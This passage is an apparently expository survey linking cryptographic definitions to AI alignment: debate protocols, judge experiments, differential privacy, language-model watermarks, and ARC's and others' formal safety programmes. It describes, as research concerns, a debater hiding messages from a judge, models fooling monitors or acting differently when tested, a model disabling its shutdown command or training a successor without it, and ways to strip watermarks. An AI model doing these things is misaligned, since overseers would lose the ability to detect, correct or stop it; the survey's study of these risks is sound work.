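In such an equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction $1 - 5\varepsilon$ of the questions correctly if the assumptions about her arguments each fail with probability at most $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$. With $\rho = 4$ and a depth of five, guaranteeing 95% accuracy requires each assumption to fail on at most about 2.4 questions in a million. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities. Three researchers who then joined as authors found and corrected the error.

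### Sampling the subclaims

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen later simplified the method in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In their protocol, Alice answers each subclaim. Bob first checks whether her conclusion would change too easily if some of the answers were wrong. If so, she loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument.

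For example, Alice might claim that 66 of 99 published papers, and therefore a majority, support an assumption. If the majority does not, at least 17 of her 66 claims are false, and Bob will find a false one with probability at least $17/66$, or about one in four, by checking one at random. If she claims only 50 supporting papers, a single false claim would overturn the majority, so Bob would have to check them all. The protocol rejects that argument even if it is true.

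If each level exposes a lie with probability at least $1/\rho$, one debate of depth $d$ exposes it with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. For $\rho = 4$ and a depth of five, this lower bound is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates would catch a false claim 99% of the time. With 99 subclaims at each step, checking every one would take about 9.5 billion judgments.

The guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the 2025 theorem's held only on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, so neither player has to know how the other will play. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better while treating human judgment as a black box. Finding a flaw in an argument in which every step has sensitivity $\rho$ takes at least on the order of $\rho^d$ judgments.

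Bob's random choice now mostly replaces the knowledge of the flaw that he relied on in 2018, which brings debate closer to an ordinary interactive proof. Chen and colleagues remove Bob altogether for arguments whose conclusion stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong. One of their protocols lets a verifier check a single prover with around $1/\varepsilon$ questions to the oracle, but it is sound only against provers with limited computing power. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof with one prover can do this checking for every computation with an oracle.

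Other researchers train AI systems to act as the prover. In 2024, Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum introduced "self-proving models", which answer a question and then prove the answer to a verifier in an interactive proof. The verifier rejects false answers with high probability on every question, but the model only has to prove true ones on average. The method works for questions that already have interactive proofs, so it doesn't extend to human judgment. Li and colleagues also mention a system for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

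### Experiments with human and AI judges

The theorems assume that the judge answers the final, simple questions correctly. Experiments in 2026 tested how well people and models judge whole debates, with mixed results.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read a debate between two language models about a detective story. One model accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use one of four rhetorical devices: repeated emphasis on an early impression, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. None of the devices had a statistically significant effect by itself. The researchers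 had also discarded rewritten debates that failed to sway any of six AI judges, so the result applies to rhetoric selected for its persuasiveness, not to typical rhetoric.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. There were only four stories, and each used a single speaking order, so differences between the stories may explain some of this gap. If the two groups were about the same size, as the design intended, overall accuracy was about 52%, barely better than chance. The study had no group that judged without a debate, so it does not show whether debate helped or hurt.

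*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the judges' own beliefs before the debate as a baseline. In five experiments with 507 people, on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries, debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but its own statistical test does not support this ($p = 1.0$). According to the title, AI judges weaker than the debaters did not improve in the same way. This matters for cost, because developers would want AI judges to decide most debates in training.

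A cooperative format may suit weak judges better than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the two systems worked through their disagreement together instead of competing. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3% on average for the weakest AI judge but lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger ones. These figures come from one pair of models.

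Earlier studies were more encouraging, but most gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that people answered 88% of questions about a hidden story correctly after a debate, against 60% without one. Debaters in such experiments can quote the story, so the judge gets facts as well as arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) contrasts these experiments with later tests in mathematics, coding and logic, where debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer. The hidden text stands in for the debaters' superior ability, and the smaller gains suggest that it is an imperfect substitute.

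### A judge with biases

Irving and colleagues foresaw the difficulty with human judges. They argued that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve, but they did not know whether people meet that threshold. If people do not, they suggested selecting or training better judges, taking majority votes, or using debate only on questions that people judge well.

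Majority votes help only if each judge is right more often than wrong. If every judge has a 41% chance of being right, a majority of eleven independent judges is right about 27% of the time. Training may be more promising. In the detective study, people who identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for others. Those who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist, as some researchers have proposed for courtrooms, but these correlations don't establish whether it would work.

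### Questions without a formal statement

Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist who worked on alignment at OpenAI for two years, says the team there hoped theorems such as IP = PSPACE would show how a weak verifier could make a powerful AI tell the truth. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, he objects that these theorems all assume one can state mathematically what one wants to verify. For a claim such as "this AI will be nice and will do what I want", he asks, "Isn't that, like, 90% of the problem?" He still hopes the approach will lead to something.

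The oracle model is a partial reply. The debate theorems need only a judge who can answer the small questions at the end, not a formula for good behaviour. But someone still has to specify how those answers combine into an answer to the large question. If the judge's answers are systematically wrong, the theorems guarantee agreement with the wrong answers. Li and colleagues think better protocols would have to look inside the black box somehow, but they consider it implausible that the methods behind IP = PSPACE will carry over, since one would have to "read the code" of human judgment.

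### Training and optimal play

The guarantees concern optimal play or an equilibrium, and none of them shows that training will reach either. In 2018 Irving and colleagues pointed to programs that had become very strong at Go by playing against themselves, but the rules of Go determine the winner exactly. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable with their protocol because honesty is a dominant strategy, but they have not trained a system with it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers could at least tell whether training had succeeded, because without sound arguments Alice's average payoff would stay below a known level.

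In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, and their co-authors outline an argument that an AI system doing research inside an AI company would not sabotage its work. The argument depends on four claims: the system has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest once in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. The debate theorems bear mainly on the second claim. The paper presents the other three as open research problems, including how to ensure that training explores enough alternative strategies.

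Even when the verdict is correct, Alice may have influenced what else the judge believes, because she can often choose among several true arguments. Holland and colleagues show this for the doubly-efficient protocol, where the judge tolerates small errors in Alice's probabilities. She can shift them slightly to convey a hidden message without reducing her chance of winning, and the amount she conveys can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their measure of this amount is zero exactly when the judge's view of the debate is independent of the hidden message, given the question, much as Shannon required a ciphertext to be independent of the plaintext. They propose an additional check for errors that persist over several rounds, which reduces how much Alice can convey but does not guarantee that she conveys nothing.

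## Two later uses of the definition: private databases and watermarked text

Semantic security compares what an adversary can learn with a ciphertext to what she could learn without one. Researchers later tried the same kind of comparison on two problems in which nobody sends a secret message. One was publishing statistics without exposing the people they describe, and the other was marking text so that its origin can be checked.

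### Dalenius's goal

In 1977, five years before Goldwasser and Micali's conference paper, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not learn without access. This is almost semantic security, with the database in place of the ciphertext. But in *Differential Privacy* (2006), Dwork proved that a database cannot both give useful answers and meet a version of this goal modelled on semantic security. She credits the proof to joint work with Moni Naor.

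Her example concerns the height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter. Suppose Gross's exact height is a secret, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. An attacker who has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can look up the average and work out her height. Someone who has heard the same remark but cannot use the database learns very little. Gross could not have protected herself by staying out of the database, because the attack works whether or not it contains her record.

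The remark about Gross works like a ciphertext, with the Lithuanian average as the key. Dwork used this idea to extend the example to other databases and other secrets. In a small version of her argument, the database answers four yes-or-no questions:

1. The answers are 1011, and nobody can predict them without using the database.
2. The secret about some individual is 0110.
3. Someone who knows both strings publishes a hint, with a 1 wherever they differ. The hint is 1101.
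4. An attacker gets 1011 from the database, compares it with the hint and recovers 0110.
5. A person without the database sees only 1101. Every secret is as likely as before, because each would give this hint for some set of answers.

The full proof assumes that the answers are unpredictable enough to hide the secret, and it first converts them into nearly random digits. It also covers databases that add small errors to their answers, by extracting the key with a method that tolerates them.

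### Why encryption escapes the argument

The simulation form of semantic security also allows for outside information, but the same attack fails there. Whoever prepares the hint may know the plaintext but cannot predict the ciphertext, which depends on the sender's random bits. The definition also requires the ciphertext to be useless to the eavesdropper, while a database has to give its users some information.

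*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) traces the difference between encryption and private databases to the number of parties. Encryption has a sender, a receiver and an eavesdropper, and the receiver has a private key that the eavesdropper lacks. A database has only a curator, who holds the data, and an analyst, who asks questions. The analyst should learn from the answers but may also be the attacker, so the curator cannot withhold information from the attacker without also withholding it from the analyst.

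One could try to save Dalenius's goal by considering only outside information that an attacker might reasonably have. Dwork and Roth doubt that anyone can determine what that information includes. For example, the analyst of a government database might work for a large search engine company, and nobody can say what she already knows.

### Differential privacy

Dwork's solution was to change what the definition compares. Differential privacy compares the results from a database that contains a person's record with the results from the same database without it. A randomised procedure $K$ gives $\varepsilon$-differential privacy if, for all databases $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in at most one record, and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

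$$\Pr[K(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[K(D_2) \in S].$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding or removing one person multiplies the probability of any result by at most 1.105. The same limit applies to the probability of any consequence of the result, such as an insurer refusing someone cover.

Randomised response, a survey technique, meets this definition. According to *Optimal Differentially Private Mechanisms for Randomised Response*, Stanley Warner introduced it in 1965, using a spinner to choose which of two questions each person answered. Dwork and Roth describe a version with coins. Each respondent privately tosses a coin and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, he tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

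Suppose the question is whether a student has cheated in an exam. A student who cheated says "yes" with probability 3/4, and one who didn't says it with probability 1/4. A student's true answer therefore changes the probability of either reply by a factor of 3, so $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, or about 1.1.

If 300 of 1,000 students have cheated, the researcher can expect $225 + 175 = 400$ to say "yes". She doubles this 40% and subtracts 50 percentage points to get the true rate of 30%. She also learns something about each student. Before the survey, she would have given any particular student a 30% chance of having cheated. Of the 400 who say "yes", 225 cheated, or 56%. Semantic security would not allow this gain, while differential privacy limits it, since one reply can multiply the odds that a student cheated by at most 3.

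Making $\varepsilon$ negligible would remove the gain, but it would also make the survey useless. Changing one record at a time can turn any database into any other of the same size, and each change multiplies probabilities by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. With 1,000 students and $\varepsilon$ equal to one in a million, changing every record multiplies them by at most about 1.001. The survey would then give practically the same results for a class of cheats as for a class of honest students. An encryption scheme should make all plaintexts look alike in this way, but a survey should give different results for such different classes.

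Dwork and Roth use a similar step-by-step argument to show that privacy requires randomness, as public-key encryption does. Suppose a deterministic procedure gives different answers for two databases. If one database is turned into the other one record at a time, at least one of those changes must change the answer. An attacker who knows all the other records can then use the answer to tell the old value of that record from the new one.

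### Noise and accuracy

A trusted curator can get more accurate results by collecting true answers and adding noise only to the total. Exact totals are unsafe even for large groups. An attacker could ask how many people in a medical database carry the sickle cell trait, then ask how many people not named X carry it, and subtract to learn whether X does.

Changing one record changes a count by at most 1. Dwork's method adds a random number $x$ with probability density proportional to $e^{-|x|/\sigma}$, where $\sigma = 1/\varepsilon$ for a count. In the cheating survey, with $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3 students. For the same $\varepsilon$, the estimate from randomised response has a standard deviation of about 27 students, but the students don't have to trust a curator with their true answers.

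Privacy losses add up as the curator answers more questions. After ten independent rounds of the coin survey, the odds that a student cheated could be as much as $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ times what they were before. A curator therefore has to limit the total $\varepsilon$, not just the $\varepsilon$ for each answer.

Differential privacy does not protect Terry Gross from the remark about her height. Dwork and Roth give a more practical example, in which a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer and an insurer raises the premiums of a man it knows to be a smoker. The study has harmed him, but this is not a breach of privacy under the definition, because the conclusion would have been the same without his record. The guarantee is narrower, but it holds whatever the attacker already knows. For almost all the methods in Dwork and Roth's book, it also holds against unlimited computing power,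 so it needs no hardness assumption.

### Undetectable watermarks

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. A simple watermark uses a secret key to select half the vocabulary and raises the probability of those tokens, so that someone with the key can count them. But this changes the text, perhaps for the worse, and users may notice.

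Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, define a watermark that users cannot notice. It has to meet three conditions:

- Undetectability: without the key, no efficient adversary can tell the marked model from the original.
- Soundness: text that someone produces independently of the key has only a negligible chance of setting off the detector.
- Completeness: the detector recognises marked text, except with negligible probability, if the model made enough random choices in writing it.

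The first condition is a form of computational indistinguishability. The adversary $D$ can send any prompts she likes to the original model $M$ and to a second system, which is either $M$ again or the marked model $W$. She can choose each prompt after reading the earlier responses. For every efficient $D$,

$$\left|\Pr[D^{M,M} = 1] - \Pr[D^{M,W} = 1]\right|$$

must be negligible in the security parameter $\lambda$. If the watermark made the text worse in a way that any efficient test could measure, $D$ could use that test to win, so the definition also protects quality.

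With watermarked text, the user reads all the text and may also be the adversary, as the analyst of a database may be. But the person who runs the detector has a key that the user lacks, and the definition requires hiding only whether the text has a watermark.

### How the mark gets into the text

Christ and colleagues first write each token as a string of bits, about 17 for GPT-4. Suppose the original model would make the next bit a 1 with probability 0.7. The marked model takes a secret number $u$ between 0 and 1, and writes 1 if $u$ is at most 0.7 and 0 otherwise. To someone who doesn't know $u$, the bit is still 1 with probability 0.7.

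The detector has each bit's secret number $u$ but not the prompt or the model's probabilities. It gives a 1 the score $\ln(1/u)$ and a 0 the score $\ln(1/(1-u))$. If $u = 0.2$, a 1 scores 1.61 and a 0 scores 0.22. Text unrelated to the secret numbers averages 1 per bit. Marked text averages about 1.69 per bit if 0 and 1 were equally likely at each position, and less if the bits were more predictable. Over 1,000 evenly balanced bits, marked text totals about 1,693 on average, while unrelated text totals about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 32.

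Using the same secret numbers for every response would reveal the watermark, because the same prompt would always produce the same answer. Christ and colleagues instead compute the numbers with a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs no efficient adversary can tell from random ones. The model writes the opening of each response with ordinary randomness until that opening is extremely unlikely to repeat, then uses it as the function's input. The detector tries each stretch of the text as a possible input.

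This is the main advance over earlier schemes. The scheme Scott Aaronson designed at OpenAI is indistinguishable from the original model only if no two responses share a run of tokens of a certain length, and an adversary who chooses the prompts can easily produce such a run.

### What Christ and colleagues proved

Christ and colleagues construct a watermark that meets all three conditions for any language model, assuming that one-way functions exist, which is a weaker assumption than public-key encryption needs. Some assumption about computing power is unavoidable, because an adversary with unlimited time could collect enough responses and try every possible key, looking for one under which the detector flags too many of them.

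The text also has to be unpredictable. If a model always gives the same answer to a question, any watermark in that answer would be noticeable. Christ and colleagues measure unpredictability in bits, so a response that the model had a 1 in 1,024 chance of writing has ten bits of unpredictability. Their theorem guarantees detection when a response of $L$ bits has unpredictability on the order of $\lambda\sqrt{L}$. Ignoring the constant factor, with $\lambda = 128$, even a response made of fair coin tosses would have to be 16,384 bits long, or about 960 tokens. Text that is a quarter as unpredictable per bit would have to be sixteen times as long.

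Detection is guaranteed only if a long enough stretch of the original text survives. Paraphrasing can destroy the watermark, as can asking for an answer in French and translating it. Users can also ask the model to put an emoji between every two words and then delete the emojis themselves, which leaves no consecutive tokens from the original output for the detector to check.

Christ and colleagues also proved that users can remove any undetectable watermark, at least when they can specify how a response begins. The user asks for a response and keeps only its first token. She then asks for a continuation, again keeps one token, and repeats this until the text is complete. Each token must have almost the same probabilities as in the original model, since otherwise she could detect the mark by repeating the request. The finished text is therefore practically unmarked. At 2023 GPT-4 prices, this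 would have raised the cost of an 8,000-token response from $0.48 to about $960.

### Use and research by late 2025

OpenAI never used Aaronson's watermark. In a talk he published in late 2025, Aaronson says the company worried, among other things, that customers would dislike it and switch to a competitor. Google DeepMind has deployed a very similar method in its Gemini models as part of SynthID. But people have to apply to use the detector, and according to Aaronson the company has approved few of them, so the method does little to help the many teachers who have asked him how to catch students using AI.

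Provable undetectability and practical use were still largely separate. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, December 2025) presents two schemes. It tests one for robustness and efficiency on two small language models, and proves that the other, a theoretical scheme, is undetectable under cryptographic assumptions. Aaronson would like a watermark in the ideas themselves, which would survive translation and paraphrase, but he says researchers still have to work out how to define one.

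The 1982 definition had to be changed for both problems. Dwork had to recognise that the recipient and the attacker were the same person, choose two different situations to compare, and accept a small but not negligible difference between them. Christ and colleagues had a key, so they could keep the difference negligible, but they had to compare two models instead of two messages, exclude predictable text, and accept that a determined user can remove the watermark.

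## What mathematics a definition of alignment would need

Loosely, an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what the people responsible for it want. Nobody has turned this into a definition as exact as semantic security. The 1982 result had six parts: an adversary with limited computing power, a definition of failure, an ideal case for comparison, a hardness assumption, a reduction, and a scheme that met the definition. Alignment researchers have candidates for several of these parts, but few serve the same purpose as the originals.

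### The adversary and the failure

Goldwasser and Micali's eavesdropper is an outsider who did not help make the key. In alignment, the adversary may be the trained system itself. Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that training has heavily optimised a model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them.

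A limit on the system's computing power is easy to state but helps less than it does in encryption. The receiver of a ciphertext can decrypt it because she knows a secret that the eavesdropper doesn't. An overseer usually has fewer resources than the system and no secret to make up for it.

The 1982 definition measured failure by how much more often an eavesdropper guesses $f(m)$ than someone without the ciphertext. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives one of the more careful descriptions of failure in alignment. An AI system has gone rogue if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown or manipulating its own training. Humans lose control when rogue systems become the dominant actors on the planet. Carlsmith does not count power that people hand over voluntarily, and he discusses borderline cases, such as when the designer's intent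 is unclear. People can use this description to argue about scenarios, but no program could evaluate it.

ARC works with a narrower failure. Let $M$ be the system, $D$ the distribution of its inputs, and $C$ a program that outputs 1 for a catastrophic response and 0 for any other. The quantity to keep small is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[C(M(x))],$$

the probability of a catastrophe on a random input. This is exact once someone supplies $C$ and $D$. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) suggests building $C$ from existing AI models, but warns that a cleverer $M$ could learn to fool it.

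The distribution $D$ is also a problem, because nobody can write down what people will ask a future model and how often. Goldwasser and Micali avoided this by requiring security for every distribution of messages, which is feasible because their scheme treats all messages alike. The same requirement for an AI system would mean that no input may cause a catastrophe.

### The ideal case

Semantic security compares an adversary who has the ciphertext with a guesser who doesn't. The obvious counterpart for alignment is to compare the world with the AI system to the world without it, but a definition can't require the two to match, because a useful system is supposed to change the world, just as a useful database has to inform its users.

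Another candidate is a system whose actions the user would approve of on reflection. Winer favours a version that helps users according to their current preferences and leaves hard questions to their future selves. The system could then do well by influencing those future selves, so the ideal case has to distinguish making the world good from making the user think it is good. In encryption, the eavesdropper cannot change the baseline. Winer thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align a system to.

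### Hardness on the wrong side

Encryption can rely on the difficulty of factoring because the receiver, unlike the eavesdropper, doesn't need to factor. In alignment, hard problems more often hinder the overseer. For example, deciding whether any input makes a neural network output 1 is NP-hard. Most cryptographers also believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, which would mean a program can be rewritten so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a model's parameters were obfuscated this way, inspecting them would not help the overseer.

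Aaronson describes one way computational hardness could help the overseer. Developers could train a model to shut down on a secret command and hide the command in the parameters, so that even the model could not feasibly find it. But the model might still easily disable the command without finding it. It could wrap itself in code that overwrites any output that looks like a shutdown, or train a successor without the command. Aaronson leaves open how to define a command that a model can remove only by doing unacceptable damage to its own abilities.

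### Tests that look like tests

A reduction would have to show that any misbehaving system can solve some problem believed to be hard, and nobody has found a suitable problem.

In the 1984 proof, the ciphertexts that the reduction gives the adversary have exactly the same distribution as ordinary ones, so she cannot detect a test and change her behavior in response. Developers also have no way to generate test situations that an AI system cannot distinguish from ordinary use. Aaronson describes a model that says whatever people want to hear because it has detected that they are testing it, and asks how anyone could discover this without theorems about prompts unlike those in training.

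Alignment has no general definition, and no construction either, at least for general-purpose systems. The lack of a definition need not be discouraging, since in 1981 the general definition came after the construction. Four research programmes are trying to supply some of the missing parts.

### Heuristic arguments

ARC's programme starts from the way mathematicians estimate things they cannot prove. A random number near $x$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln x$. If the primality of $x$ and $x + 2$ were independent, both would be prime with probability about $1/(\ln x)^2$, and summing this over $x$ up to a million gives about 6,250 pairs. Correcting for known dependences, mainly that $x + 2$ is odd whenever $x$ is an odd prime, raises the estimate to about 8,250, close to the true count of 8,169.

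Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call the default step in this argument the presumption of independence. This presumption can fail badly. For $x$ and $x + 1$, it also predicts thousands of prime pairs, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. The estimate is therefore open to revision whenever someone points out a connection.

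Christiano and colleagues propose to formalise such reasoning with a heuristic estimator. A proof verifier takes a statement and a proposed proof, and outputs "true", "false" or "don't know". A heuristic estimator takes a statement and a set of arguments, and always outputs a probability. They list six properties a good estimator should have. For example, its estimates should add up as expectations do, it should accept proofs, and irrelevant arguments should not change its estimates. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six.

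In 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. Sampling is impractical for very rare events. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is $10^{-18}$, and seeing it once would take about $10^{18}$ samples. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, using about three million samples.

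The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that this kind of knowledge always exists. For every type of network $M$ there should be an estimator $G$, and for every setting $\theta$ of its parameters a short explanation $\pi$, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

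The right-hand side is the average squared error of $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples, and $G$ may take only about as long as running the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. The input has two parts, $c$ and $x$, because otherwise $\pi$ could contain the answer, whereas with a random $c$ there are too many answers to write down.

$G$ must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not defined. Winer's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 sampled $n$-bit inputs, but a rough argument from its structure suggests an average of 0. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator counts the 100 known cases, keeps the estimate of 0 for all other inputs, and gives $100/2^n$. Under this rule, good behaviour on tests is not evidence that a system will behave well on untested inputs.

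### ARC's theorem on random networks

The best result so far concerns networks with random parameters. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of neural network, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.

The average output of a single unit can be computed without sampling. Suppose the unit receives $3x_1 + 4x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with the standard normal distribution, and outputs this value if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The input is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, so the average output is $5/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 1.995$. An estimate from ten thousand samples would typically be off by about 0.03.

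In later layers, the inputs are neither independent nor exactly normal. Wu and colleagues track the inputs' averages, correlations and a series of higher-order corrections, called cumulants, from layer to layer. For a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, sampling takes time on the order of $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$. Their method takes time on the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$ if $\varepsilon^2$ is at most on the order of $1/n^2$.

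The theorem covers units that compute polynomials. In experiments with the usual kind of unit, four hidden layers and a width of 256, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as sampling. According to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), it often took longer than sampling on actual hardware, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise it. For rare events, using about as much computation as $N$ samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30%. ARC has also published methods for averages of random products.

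The main gap is that deployed networks are trained, not random. Training creates structure that the method does not track, and the estimator would need an explanation $\pi$ of that structure. ARC hopes to build the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself. This would also get around obfuscation by recording structure as it forms. Winer admits that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this kind.

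ARC's Eric Neyman has asked whether a short digest of the training process could replace the full record. Aaronson's possible counterexample uses the arithmetic behind RSA. Let the training data be a very long number $x$ and the trained model be $b^x$ modulo $N$, where $N$ is a product of two secret primes. Someone with $x$ can also compute $c^x$ modulo $N$ for any other $c$. The remainder when $x$ is divided by $\phi(N)$ is a short digest that would work as well. With $N = 77$ and $x = 127$, the digest is 7, because $\phi(77) = 60$. But nobody knows how to compute this digest without factoring $N$.

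### The no-coincidence conjecture

A related conjecture by Christiano would give the overseer something like a favourable assumption. A random network that reads 20 bits and outputs ten numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, should output ten negative numbers for about one input in 1,024, or about 1,000 of the roughly one million possible inputs. It would be extremely unlikely for a network to have no such inputs unless its structure explained why. Christiano conjectures that whenever a network has none, there is a short explanation that a program can check quickly, and that for 99% of random networks no false explanation would pass the check.

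He first stated this for random circuits. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), Aaronson and his student John Dunbar worked out when the question makes sense for neural networks. A very wide network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent only if each unit computes a nonlinear function that averages zero on normally distributed inputs. The usual function, ReLU, averages about 0.4, so it meets this condition only after one subtracts that average.

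The paper takes no position on whether the conjecture is true. Aaronson is sceptical in his talk, because a network might avoid all the bad outputs for some inscrutable reason. The overseer could then have a system that is safe for reasons nobody can efficiently verify.

### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy's programme starts from regret, a quantity in learning theory. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent could have earned with the best policy and the reward it earned. The best policy serves as the ideal case, and an agent fails if its average regret does not shrink as it learns.

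Standard theorems about regret usually assume that the agent's list of hypotheses includes a correct model of the world. A real agent cannot hold such a model because it is much smaller than the world. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected payoff under the worst distribution in the set. Suppose an agent knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7. A bet that pays 10 on heads is worth at least 4 on average, so the agent prefers the bet to a certain payment of 3.5 but would rather have a certain payment of 4.5.

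In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy let an opponent choose any distribution in the set, based on everything that has happened so far. They characterise the problems in which regret grows no faster than time raised to some power less than one. They do not address how much computation the agent needs.

Most of these theorems also assume that no mistake is permanent. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) dropped this assumption by letting the agent hand some decisions to an adviser who avoids irreversible mistakes. The proof covers only finite numbers of situations, actions and hypotheses, and relying on the adviser moves part of the safety problem to the adviser.

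The main gap in these theorems is that they compare an agent with the best policy for a given reward without establishing that the reward represents what people want. They also concern idealised learners rather than neural networks trained in the usual way.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues described the third programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They ask for a world model that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The British research agency ARIA committed £59 million to this approach in its Safeguarded AI programme.

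Formal verification has had its best results on small systems with precise specifications. In 2017, for example, the program Reluplex proved properties of 300-unit neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Exact methods of this kind can take exponential time, so faster tools compute bounds instead.

For example, a network might take an input $x$ between 0 and 1 and add the outputs of two units. One unit outputs $x - 0.5$ if this is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same with $0.5 - x$. Each unit's output is at most 0.5, so the tool can certify that the sum is at most 1. The sum never exceeds 0.5, because at most one unit's output is positive at a time, but the tool bounds each unit separately and so doesn't find this tighter limit. If the specification required an output below 0.6, the tool would fail to certify this network even though it is safe, but it would never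 certify an unsafe network.

The world model is the main gap. The proof holds only as far as the model is correct, and a model for a system that advises a government or designs drugs would have to cover people's behaviour or human biology. The proof assumes that the model is correct, much as a cryptographic proof assumes that a problem such as factoring is hard. But mathematicians have studied factoring for centuries, while each new use of an AI system may need a new model.

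### Empirical assumptions

The short post *A perspective on AI safety* proposes keeping the structure of a cryptographic proof but replacing the hardness assumption with a regularity observed in real models. Researchers state this regularity as an assumption, specify the attacker and the goal, and derive a defence whose guarantee depends on the assumption. Attackers then test the assumption directly. If a defence breaks, its designers can find out whether the assumption was false or the algorithm was wrong.

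In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues come close to giving the worked example that the post lacks. They estimate the probability that each of many prompts produces a harmful response, and find that the highest probability in the sample rises predictably with the number of prompts. Assuming that this trend continues, they forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested.

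Trusting a trend measured on today's models resembles believing that factoring is hard, because both rest on experience. But factoring does not change when people study it. The trend could fail for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, or for a new kind of user. Small samples also cannot rule out a single secret trigger phrase, because its effect would not appear in the trend.

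### Arguments that certification is impossible

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure can certify alignment if it must have three properties: it never certifies a misaligned system, never rejects an aligned one, and runs in polynomial time. The argument consists of two theorems. The first has three premises:

1. Alignment depends only on how a system responds to inputs, and some systems are aligned while others are not.
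2. The procedure must give the right verdict on every system in a very broad class.
3. For such a class, the decision is NP-hard for ordinary networks and undecidable for systems that can run any program.

Agarwal notes that the undecidable case does not strictly apply to language models with a fixed context window and finite precision, so for them the result depends on NP-hardness and on P and NP being different.

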